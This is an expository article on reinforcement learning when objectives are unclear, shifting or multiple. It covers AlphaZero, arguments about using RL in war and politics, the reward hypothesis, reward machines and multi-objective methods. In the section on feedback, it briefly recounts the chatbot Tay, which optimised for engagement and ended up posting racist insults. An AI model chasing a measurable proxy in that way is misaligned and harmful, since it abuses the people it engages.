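# Reinforcement learning with non-stationary, underspecified or learned objectives

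## What a fixed win condition gives a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical signal. Its most famous results are in games such as chess and Go, where these programs play better than any person. The rules of a game supply the reward because they determine who has won. Most human undertakings have no such rule. A government at war pursues several aims at once, argues over their priority, revises them as events unfold, and may not know for years whether it has achieved them. Researchers have developed methods for training programs when there are many objectives, when the objective changes, or when nobody can state it in advance. People disagree about whether these methods could extend superhuman skill from games to war and politics, and much of the disagreement is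 about what the win condition contributes in a game.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment (in chess, the position on the board), takes an action (a move) and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that determines the agent's reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what comes next.

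Training aims at the return, the total of the rewards over an episode, and not at the next reward alone. A research group under NATO gives the usual formula in its review of military applications, Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*. In slightly simplified notation, the task is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

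J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, s₀ the starting state, T the number of steps, and E an average over everything uncertain. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Schadd and colleagues note that analysts typically set γ to 1 for a mission with a fixed end, so that a late reward counts in full.

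A reward may come long after the action that earned it, so many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. A chess player makes a similar estimate when judging at a glance that a position is better for White. The agent acts, compares the result with its prediction, corrects its value function, its policy or both, and acts again. It must sometimes experiment, because a policy that only repeats what has worked so far never discovers anything better. The mathematics does not determine where the rewards come from or whether they are the right ones.

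### How AlphaZero learns from the final score

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shows how much a system can learn from the rules of a game without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each copy uses a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. For any position, the network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end.

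Training is a loop that begins with the program playing against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, simulating many continuations and favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has so far visited little. The search ends in a set of probabilities over moves, which the paper also writes as π, and the program picks its move from these. It does the same for the other side. At the end of the game the rules score the final position: z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then makes many small corrections to θ so as to reduce the quantity

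l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the real one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. The third, weighted by c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

In that formula, z is the only measure of play that comes from outside the program. The network produces p and v, and the search guided by the network produces π. Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, evaluated a position using a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and trapped pieces. AlphaZero was given no such list, so anything it learned about an exposed king came from game results and the rules of chess.

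Silver and colleagues trained each copy of AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, and in chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours. The fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, and won 60 of 100 Go games against an earlier DeepMind program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats AlphaZero as the first proof that a game program can be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that one architecture mastered three games. Chess and shogi differ greatly in scale, with roughly 10⁴⁷ and 10⁷¹ possible positions, but the form of the final score hardly varied between the three games.

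### Four functions of the win condition

Although z is one number, it does several jobs, and outside games they can come apart.

A fixed win condition ranks every finished game as better than, worse than or equal to any other. The spacing between the scores also determines how much risk is worth taking. A draw scores halfway between a loss and a win, so the program should give up a certain draw for a gamble only if the gamble wins more often than it loses. This spacing is a convention, and a player who must win the last round to take the tournament would need different scores, because a draw is then worth no more than a loss. DeepMind's earlier Go program estimated only the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues changed the target to the expected outcome so that draws, and potentially other results, could be counted. The method can therefore work with many different rankings, but somebody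 has to provide one.

The rules also determine each game's score, so scoring requires only computing time. AlphaZero's training used some 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats (4,096 in each of 700,000 steps), and no person had to assess any of them. Self-play keeps the scores informative because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so even a small improvement affects the results. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, described this effect in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), saying that your opponent immediately turns whatever you discover against you.

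A fixed win condition and a perfect simulator are separate advantages, though they are easily confused. AlphaZero had both, since the rules of chess determine the result of each move as well as who has won. In the same article, Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, pointed out that all such results came from settings that can be simulated perfectly. A robot that screws the cap on a bottle, for example, has a clear criterion of success but no perfect simulator. An economist, on the other hand, could run a model of a country a million times and still not know which outcomes to prefer.

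Another benefit is that the definition of a win stayed the same from the first random game to the last, and in the match against Stockfish. The opponent changed, because the program was playing an improving copy of itself, but the results of early games stayed correct, and no change of objective made what the network had learned about winning out of date.

Finally, both sides accept the same definition of winning. A result worth +1 to White is worth −1 to Black, so one network can learn from both sides of the board. A checkmated player cannot reject that definition, but the loser of a campaign can, by fighting on in another form or claiming success on another measure.

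A fixed win condition does not make a game easy to learn. When Quanta Magazine published its article in February 2018, machines could not yet beat the best players of StarCraft II, a war video game in which players see only the ground near their own units and a match can run to thousands of moves. A learned policy has since outperformed 99.8 per cent of the game's players, a result that Schadd and colleagues list among the best known in the field. It did so despite the hidden information and the long matches. Quanta Magazine had described what sets games apart as "In games, you can win," and in StarCraft II the goal, to eradicate the enemy, was fixed throughout.

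### The argument that war and politics are different

The most developed version of the case against transfer is *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction is filling in missing information. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs", which means deciding what is valuable and how valuable it is. In an example they used later, a machine may forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. In war, judgment means setting objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement. They argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, much as cheap bread raises the demand for butter.

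How far a machine can take over a task then depends on how good the data are and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

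AlphaZero is an extreme case of the top left cell because its payoffs can be stated in one line and its data were limitless. Automation can also work with more complex payoffs. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that when people can specify their judgment in advance, one judgment can cover many cases, as when a diagnosis leads directly to a standard treatment. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most decisions in war to be like this.

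Their other argument is that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will try to "change the problem". It may adopt tactics that are hard to detect, pursue aims nobody anticipated, corrupt the data, or attack the political will and the alliances on which the other side's judgment rests. A chess opponent can surprise you only within the game. This argument bears on both constancy and the shared standard, and it is stronger than the familiar point that war is complicated.

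Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, based the argument on institutions. Commercial AI developed under the rule of law, with abundant data and many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and anarchic. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, restated the argument with the bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute something such as territory and either can fight, at a cost. Each side can improve its position by gaining power, cutting costs, demanding more influence or reducing uncertainty. It cannot have all of these to the same degree, and the preference among them comes from outside the model. Lindsay counts the decision about what is worth killing and dying for among the judgments "that AI cannot make".

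The observation about preferences is sound, but it applies to chess as well as war, because AlphaZero's payoffs also came from outside the system. They came from the rules of chess, whereas a state's payoffs in war come from a cabinet, a public and allies who disagree. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that somebody must supply the payoffs. That does not mean people must write them by hand for every case, or that a machine could not infer them from what people choose and approve.

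The argument is also about the AI of 2020, which Goldfarb and Lindsay treated as a technology of statistical prediction, counting victory at Go as an example. The label fits AlphaZero only loosely, since the program also selects actions by search and produces its own data. They kept the framework in the full-length article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), and in a short version written early in the war in Ukraine, The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*. In the short version, they argued that questions about the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of leaders such as Putin and Zelenskyy are not really about prediction, and that only humans can answer them.

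Military research up to 2024 fits their description better than it supports their conclusion. Schadd and colleagues reviewed 20 peer-reviewed studies, drawn from the eight countries in their group, that used reinforcement learning to support defence decisions. All 20 assumed an environment whose dynamics stay the same, and all pursued either a single objective or a weighted sum of several. Only one accounted for uncertainty about the goal itself, and none had reached a field test. The reviewers observe that the objectives of real actors shift and that research typically ignores this. But they think methods now exist for multiple actors and multiple objectives, and that the simplifications are no longer necessary. The 20 studies therefore show what defence researchers had tried, which is weak evidence about what is possible.

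### Two other objections: reasoning and horizon

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international relations, raise a different objection in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). They argue that command depends on abductive reasoning, while machine learning is inductive. Induction generalises from observed cases, whereas abduction looks for the hypothesis that would best explain a puzzling fact. For example, if a retreating army has left a bridge standing, its pursuer must work out whether that means haste, a trap or a plan to return. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, and that more data or computing power will therefore not help. They consider the usual complaint, that Go is not war, too mild because it leaves the logic of the machine's decisions unexamined.

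If Hunter and Bowen are right, an agreed score for war would change nothing, because the fault would lie in how machines draw conclusions, not in what they aim at. But their argument depends on equating machine learning with induction from past examples, and AlphaZero does not fit that description well. It began with no examples and found its moves by searching through positions it generated itself. Hunter and Bowen submitted the article in November 2022 and were writing about "narrow" AI, which is built for one kind of task. They added in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. By November 2023 Lindsay, who was no enthusiast, was remarking that systems such as ChatGPT seemed to be mastering creative writing and software design. A claim that no amount of data or computing could help needs an argument that covers those systems too.

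In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept, for the sake of argument, that machines will be able to make long-term plans, and ask where superior intelligence would give an advantage. They distinguish work that others can grade on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expect AI to gain most from the first kind. In their view, an AI engineer would far outdo a human one, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one with AI advisers. They count winning a game of chess as a short-term goal, even when it takes a queen sacrifice that helps only many moves later.

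The first of their two main reasons is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one at forecasting a few days ahead, but its advantage fades over longer periods until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same of strategy, and support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examination. Heads of companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. They reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the scale. These scores are suggestive at best, because they describe whom firms appoint from within the human range and don't show what a far larger gap in ability would do.

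The other reason is about learning. If the reward comes only after H steps and each step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of receiving any useful signal shrinks exponentially with H. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, about 36 per cent of attempts survive 20 steps and about 0.6 per cent survive 100. Barak and Edelman suggest that AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess allows few moves in any position and because a program can go back to a position and try something else, which a general cannot do in a war. Self-play also helped, since every finished game yields a result for both sides however badly they play. The severity of the problem depends on whether a learner can find intermediate signals, as AlphaZero did with its value function.

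Barak and Edelman were writing about AI at the time of GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E, and said that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. One of their examples was a program that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Language models are now routinely trained this way, which supports what they expected of gradable work but means their claim about limited success outside games is out of date. The line between gradable work and other work is also less clear than they suggested. One reader of the essay replied that Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

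### Three possible limits

"War has no win condition" can mean several things. Take a government that wants a peace settlement that lasts.

The government's objective may be impossible to represent as a reward. In that case, no assignment of numbers would rank the possible courses of action as the government would after full reflection. It might, for example, refuse to trade certain aims for any amount of others. More data and faster computers would not help. The opposing view, that a sum of rewards can express any goal, is called the reward hypothesis.

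A reward can also represent the objective but be impossible for any agent to learn from. "One point if the peace holds for twenty years" is definite, but it yields only one signal in twenty years. The agent gets no second attempt from the same starting point, and by then the parties and their aims have changed. Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons applies here, as does part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about adversaries, since a problem can change faster than the agent can learn.

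The remaining possibility is that no adequate source of feedback exists. Ministers disagree about what the settlement is for, the officials who report on its progress have careers at stake, and the other side feeds them false information. Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly argue along these lines. They call defining the utility function the supreme act of judgment, which presupposes that there is a function to define, but they question who could define it and when. A measurable objective does not remove the difficulty. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, had the objective of engaging people, which is simple to measure. Racist insults turned out to engage them best, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day.

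Only a failure of representation would completely rule out reward-driven learning for such a goal. Failures of learning and feedback are matters of degree, and better algorithms, simulators or ways of consulting people may reduce them. But better feedback may not help where a society has no settled aim to learn about.

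## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This is called the reward hypothesis. If it is wrong, reward-driven learning cannot achieve some goals. Researchers have since worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and the goals of real governments sometimes don't meet them.

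### Two claims about reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a separate proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of its examples is a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger. To do this well, the squirrel needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, memory to find the nuts it has buried, and enough social intelligence to mislead rivals about where they are. The paper also cites AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames by pursuing wins alone, although Go researchers had treated these as separate problems.

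The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, whereas "Reward is enough" (2021) is about which abilities an agent acquires while pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world. A program might therefore learn to bluff, bargain and plan campaigns from a reward that doesn't match any government's real aims.

Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or social intelligence. This dispute about abilities does not settle whether every goal can be written as a reward, because AlphaZero's reward already matched what its designers wanted.

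### When a reward expresses a goal

A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's best choices the same. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences, which can differ in form and share a meaning. On their account, the meaning of a reward function is how it ranks policies, so two reward functions with the same ranking express the same goal.

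A less demanding test is whether some reward makes the desired policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this test is too easy, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. In a complicated world, a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. For example, a reward that ranked the ideal peace settlement first and everything else at random would be useless to a negotiator.

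Most of the results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Standard algorithms assume rewards of this kind.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The preferences rank histories, which are complete records of what an agent observes and does, as well as gambles between histories. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns time.

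Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A coalition that decides by unanimity can fail this condition. Suppose its members disagree about whether to accept an early peace with an amnesty for war criminals or fight on and hold trials. The coalition is not indifferent between these options. If it were, a small improvement to either one would settle the choice, but some extra reconstruction aid for the early peace would probably change nobody's mind.

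Transitivity rules out cycles. Imagine three parties of equal size that vote on whether to settle, fight on or withdraw:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Settle | Fight on | Withdraw |
| B | Fight on | Withdraw | Settle |
| C | Withdraw | Settle | Fight on |

One majority of the coalition prefers settling to fighting on, another prefers fighting on to withdrawing, and a third prefers withdrawing to settling. Each party's preferences are consistent, but the coalition has no best option. No assignment of numbers to the three options can match the coalition's preferences, because settling would need a higher number than itself.

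Under the independence axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether you get your choice or some third outcome. A government can violate this if it wants as much territory as possible, provided the chance of nuclear escalation stays below 5 per cent. It rejects a bold plan with an 8 per cent risk in favour of a cautious plan with a 4 per cent risk. Now suppose there is an even chance of an immediate truce, in which case neither plan goes ahead. The bold plan's overall risk falls to 4 per cent, so the government prefers it. If there is no truce, the government is committed to the plan it had rejected, with its 8 per cent risk.

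Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A government violates this condition if it will accept no risk of losing its capital, however much it stands to gain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a single number cannot represent such an "infinitely bad" outcome, but two ranked numbers can. The agent first compares plans by their probability of avoiding the disaster, and considers their other merits only if they tie. The paper also proves that, with suitable discounting, some fixed policy is optimal from every starting point, as with ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which permit no trade-offs may be less common in practice. Two military plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so a government that followed this rule would almost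 never choose between plans on their other merits.

The condition on time is called temporal γ-indifference. If the same event t comes before each of two possible futures, it may multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but it must not reverse the preference, and the factor must not depend on which futures are being compared. A promise can break this rule by reversing the preference between the same two futures. For example, a government might prefer to rule a province directly, but prefer to grant it autonomy if it has promised to do so in return for the province's support in a war.

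When all five conditions hold, the value u of a history obeys a simple rule, in which t is the first step and h is everything after it:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The first four conditions already guarantee a value for every history. From these values Bowling and colleagues construct a reward that works even if the condition on time fails. After each step, they pay the agent the amount by which that step has changed the value of the history so far:

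reward for t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These payments sum to the value of the whole history, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. So if a government's preferences meet the four older conditions, some reward expresses them. The fifth condition only determines whether that reward requires memory.

A common objection is that people do not choose in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern describe, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they behave in pursuing it. This reply works for a general who wants to win but miscalculates, but not for the three-party coalition, because its aims are cyclic and would remain so even if it calculated perfectly.

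### Partners who look different distances ahead

Coalitions can break the condition on time even when every member satisfies it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a person who values both work and play. Play earns 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

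| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, and again decides to play for one more day. The person therefore plays for ever, which is the worst plan in the table. Coalition partners with different time horizons, such as the next election and the next generation, could postpone a costly reform in the same way.

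Pitis proved that a Markov reward cannot, in general, combine objectives with different discount factors if the combination must be rational, stay consistent over time, and rate two options equally whenever all the objectives do. A result from the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combination must be a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. To stay consistent over time, that sum would need the same discount factor as every objective, which is impossible if theirs differ.

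Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After one day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, and the person then works as planned. The learner needs only one extra number per objective. However, a plan that is perfectly consistent over time also gives the first decision-maker control over all later ones. Pitis argues that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting old preferences fade gradually, which makes the plan somewhat less consistent.

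### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents easily stated goals that no Markov reward can express. One example needs only two states and two actions. A border official works at the north gate and the south gate on alternate days, and at each gate can either search vehicles or wave them through. The task is to treat both gates alike. Searching at both gates or waving everyone through at both is acceptable, but any mixture is not.

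A Markov reward function assigns a reward to each action at each gate separately. Let N₁ be the total discounted reward from always searching at the north gate and N₂ the total from always waving vehicles through, with S₁ and S₂ for the south gate. The two acceptable policies have totals of N₁ + S₁ and N₂ + S₂, and the two unacceptable ones have N₁ + S₂ and N₂ + S₁. Each pair adds up to N₁ + N₂ + S₁ + S₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states, and no Markov reward can express that task either, for the same reason.

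They also tested randomly chosen tasks, most of them in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a full description of the world. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

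Another of their examples has a different explanation, because it requires the agent to behave in a certain way in a state it never reaches, and no reward can distinguish policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues answer that such policies produce identical histories, so on their definition neither can be preferred to the other. Their answer holds even for a threat of retaliation that a government hopes never to carry out, because the government values the threat for its effect on the adversary, and that effect is part of what happens.

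### Giving the reward a memory

The border task can be written as a reward once the reward can depend on the past. If the official remembers the first action and earns one point for each later action that matches it, both acceptable policies earn a point every day after the first, while the mixed policies miss one every other day. Remembering the first action turns the two states into five: the starting state, and each gate combined with each possible first action. The reward is Markov again on these five states, so a standard algorithm can learn the task.

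Here it is obvious what to remember. If it were not, the agent might have to keep the whole history, and 20 days with two possible actions a day produce more than a million histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate situation almost never sees the same one twice, so it cannot learn from repetition.

A reward machine is a compromise between keeping no history and keeping all of it. It consists of a small set of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this is just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. The agent learns from the state of the world and the state of the machine together. In an example from the paper, an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum, but nothing if it does things in the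 wrong order or steps on a trap.

Ordinary reward machines have a finite memory and cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes an extension that can. Somebody must also decide which events matter, or the program must discover them. *FORM* (2025) describes a method that learns the machine from examples, in which the number of candidate rules grows roughly with the square of the number of memory states. In a peace process, the relevant events might include broken ceasefires, private assurances and insults, and a negotiator may not know in advance which will matter.

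### Several aims, risk and open options

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of goal that occur outside toy problems and found that Markov rewards cannot express most goals of each kind.

When an agent has several objectives, a single Markov reward reproduces the intended ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. This rules out judging a policy by its worst result on any objective, counting how many targets it meets, or pursuing one objective only after another has reached a minimum.

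Adding a memory does not make all of these goals expressible as a reward. Suppose a government can build only one hospital and has two equally deserving provinces. It may prefer tossing a coin to choosing one itself, because the coin gives both a fair chance. This preference violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that "receiving the hospital by a fair draw" is a different outcome from "receiving it by decree", and a reward can value it more. That reply is reasonable here, but if every violation can be redescribed in this way, the hypothesis no longer excludes anything.

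Aversion to risk can't always be written as a Markov reward. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually explain this with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can convert an existing return into such a utility for all possible histories, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has.

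*Reward is enough* seems to contradict this because it uses different definitions. It lists cautious attitudes to risk among the things a single reward can represent, but it allows the environment that issues the reward to depend on the entire history. A reward that tracks the running total can equal the increase in that total's square root, for example, which makes the certain 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. This kind of caution meets the four older conditions, so a reward with memory can represent it.

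The third kind of goal concerns what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being able to return to where you started, even if you never do. A government that wants to keep the option of negotiating has such a goal. In a known world, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But the list changes from one world to another, and no single reward works in all of them unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate consider a separate list for each world to be against the spirit of reinforcement learning, whose point is to learn in unknown worlds. An agent that learns a model of its world could in principle work out the list itself, but the list would be only as accurate as the model.

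They do not conclude that such goals are unlearnable, since specialised algorithms already exist for some goals of each of the three kinds. If the desired trade-off between objectives is a smooth function, a program can also improve its policy by following that function's slope, without first reducing the objectives to one reward.

### The case for more than one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents learn by maximising reward but deny that the reward should be a single number. They argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises and that strict priorities cannot be expressed as a single number. They add that animals have no single overall objective either. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and separate biological systems handle the two.

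Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They concede that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation.

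This goes too far as an argument about what rewards can express. If a government can consistently rank all histories and the gambles between them, and will accept a small enough risk of any loss in exchange for a gain, then one history-dependent reward captures the ranking, however many considerations it reflects. Strict priorities are an exception because they violate the second condition, called continuity. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical point about changing priorities. An agent that has seen only the combined score cannot tell how much of it came from security and how much from prosperity. If the government's priorities shift, an agent that kept separate scores can adapt almost at once.

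### Incomparable values and unstated goals

Completeness is the condition that philosophers have questioned most directly. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in a similar way. The economist Robert Aumann had criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to recognise what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not reject the reward hypothesis.

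An agent can be trained even when the preferences behind its reward are incomplete. The tasks that Abel and colleagues studied in 2021 include partial rankings, which leave some pairs of policies uncompared. A designer can look for a reward that respects every comparison the government has made, but any such reward also ranks the pairs the government left open. If the coalition that split over amnesty and trials trained an agent this way, the agent would be trained to favor one of them. Even if the agent performed very well by its reward, that choice would have come from the designer or from reward values that happened to favor one option.

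Difficulty in stating a goal is a lesser problem. Ministers may be unable to define a just peace but still able to compare any two settlements. If their comparisons meet the four older conditions, a reward exists, although nobody has written it down. Silver and colleagues suggest that human feedback can supply rewards for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind, and other methods infer a reward from people's behaviour or comparisons. The goal exists, but these methods may fail to find it because they have too little evidence or because people judge badly.

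The three parties whose majority votes form a cycle have no consistent shared goal. No reward could represent the cycle, and more votes would only confirm it. A human strategist serving this coalition would have the same problem, because a majority would prefer another option whether the strategist settled, fought on or withdrew. In practice somebody breaks the cycle, for instance by controlling the order of the votes. A reward could then represent the winning option, and either a machine or a human general could pursue it.

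## Several objectives with no agreed weights

Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets a group start training an agent before its members have agreed on their priorities. The agent receives a separate score for each objective and learns many ways of balancing them, and someone chooses one later.

### A reward with several entries

The reward at each step becomes a vector, a list with one number for each objective. If the objectives are security and prosperity, a reward of (2, −1) adds 2 to security and subtracts 1 from prosperity. The rewards for each objective add up separately, so every policy has one return for each objective.

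One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no available policy dominates. People who want more of each objective can agree to discard a dominated policy, whatever their priorities, but they may still disagree about which of the remaining policies to choose.

Choosing from the Pareto front usually involves scalarisation, which turns an outcome's scores on the separate objectives into a single number. The most common form is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an outcome of (10, 0) is worth 7. Once somebody fixes the weights, the agent has an ordinary task with one reward.

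Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods into those that train a set of policies that together approximate the front and those that train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. In the second family, the same network drives fast or gently depending on the weights. People can inspect a set of policies one by one, but the set offers only a limited number of trade-offs. A weight-conditioned policy accepts any weights, but may perform badly with weights it wasn't trained on.

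### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose three policies are available, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. Their weighted sums are:

| Weight on the first objective | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

No weighting ranks the compromise first. If w is the weight on the first objective, the two extreme policies are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), so the better one is always worth at least 5. A compromise worth (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximising a weighted sum therefore finds only the compromises on parts of the Pareto front that bulge outwards.

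Small changes in the weights can also have large effects. At w = 0.49 the agent pursues only the second objective, and at 0.51 only the first. One of the algorithms that Bonin and colleagues studied smooths these jumps by adding a bonus for varied behaviour.

A different formula can select the compromise. If the value of an outcome is the smaller of its two entries, (4, 4) is worth 4 and the extremes are worth 0. This value is harder to learn from because it doesn't add up step by step. An agent that earns (4, 0) in the morning and (0, 4) in the afternoon finishes with (4, 4), worth 4. Taking the smaller entry at each step and adding the results would give 0, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already earned on each objective.

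Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that comparing policies on one objective at a time can recover the whole Pareto front, including the compromises that weighted sums miss. Their proof relies on comparing every policy with every other, which is practical only when there are few policies. The algorithm they trained uses weighted sums instead.

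### Averages and single outcomes

Now add a policy that tosses a coin and then pursues either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Its average return is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Whether it is really better depends on when the utility, here the smaller of the two entries, enters the calculation:

| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |

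The scalarised expected return applies the utility function to the average outcome, which suits a decision that recurs often. If a relief agency sends each day's convoy to one of two provinces, a daily coin toss gives both about the same number of convoys over a year. The expected scalarised return instead averages the utilities of the individual outcomes, and it suits a decision that happens once. If a coin toss decides which side gets everything in a peace settlement, the settlement is no fairer because the other side could have won the toss.

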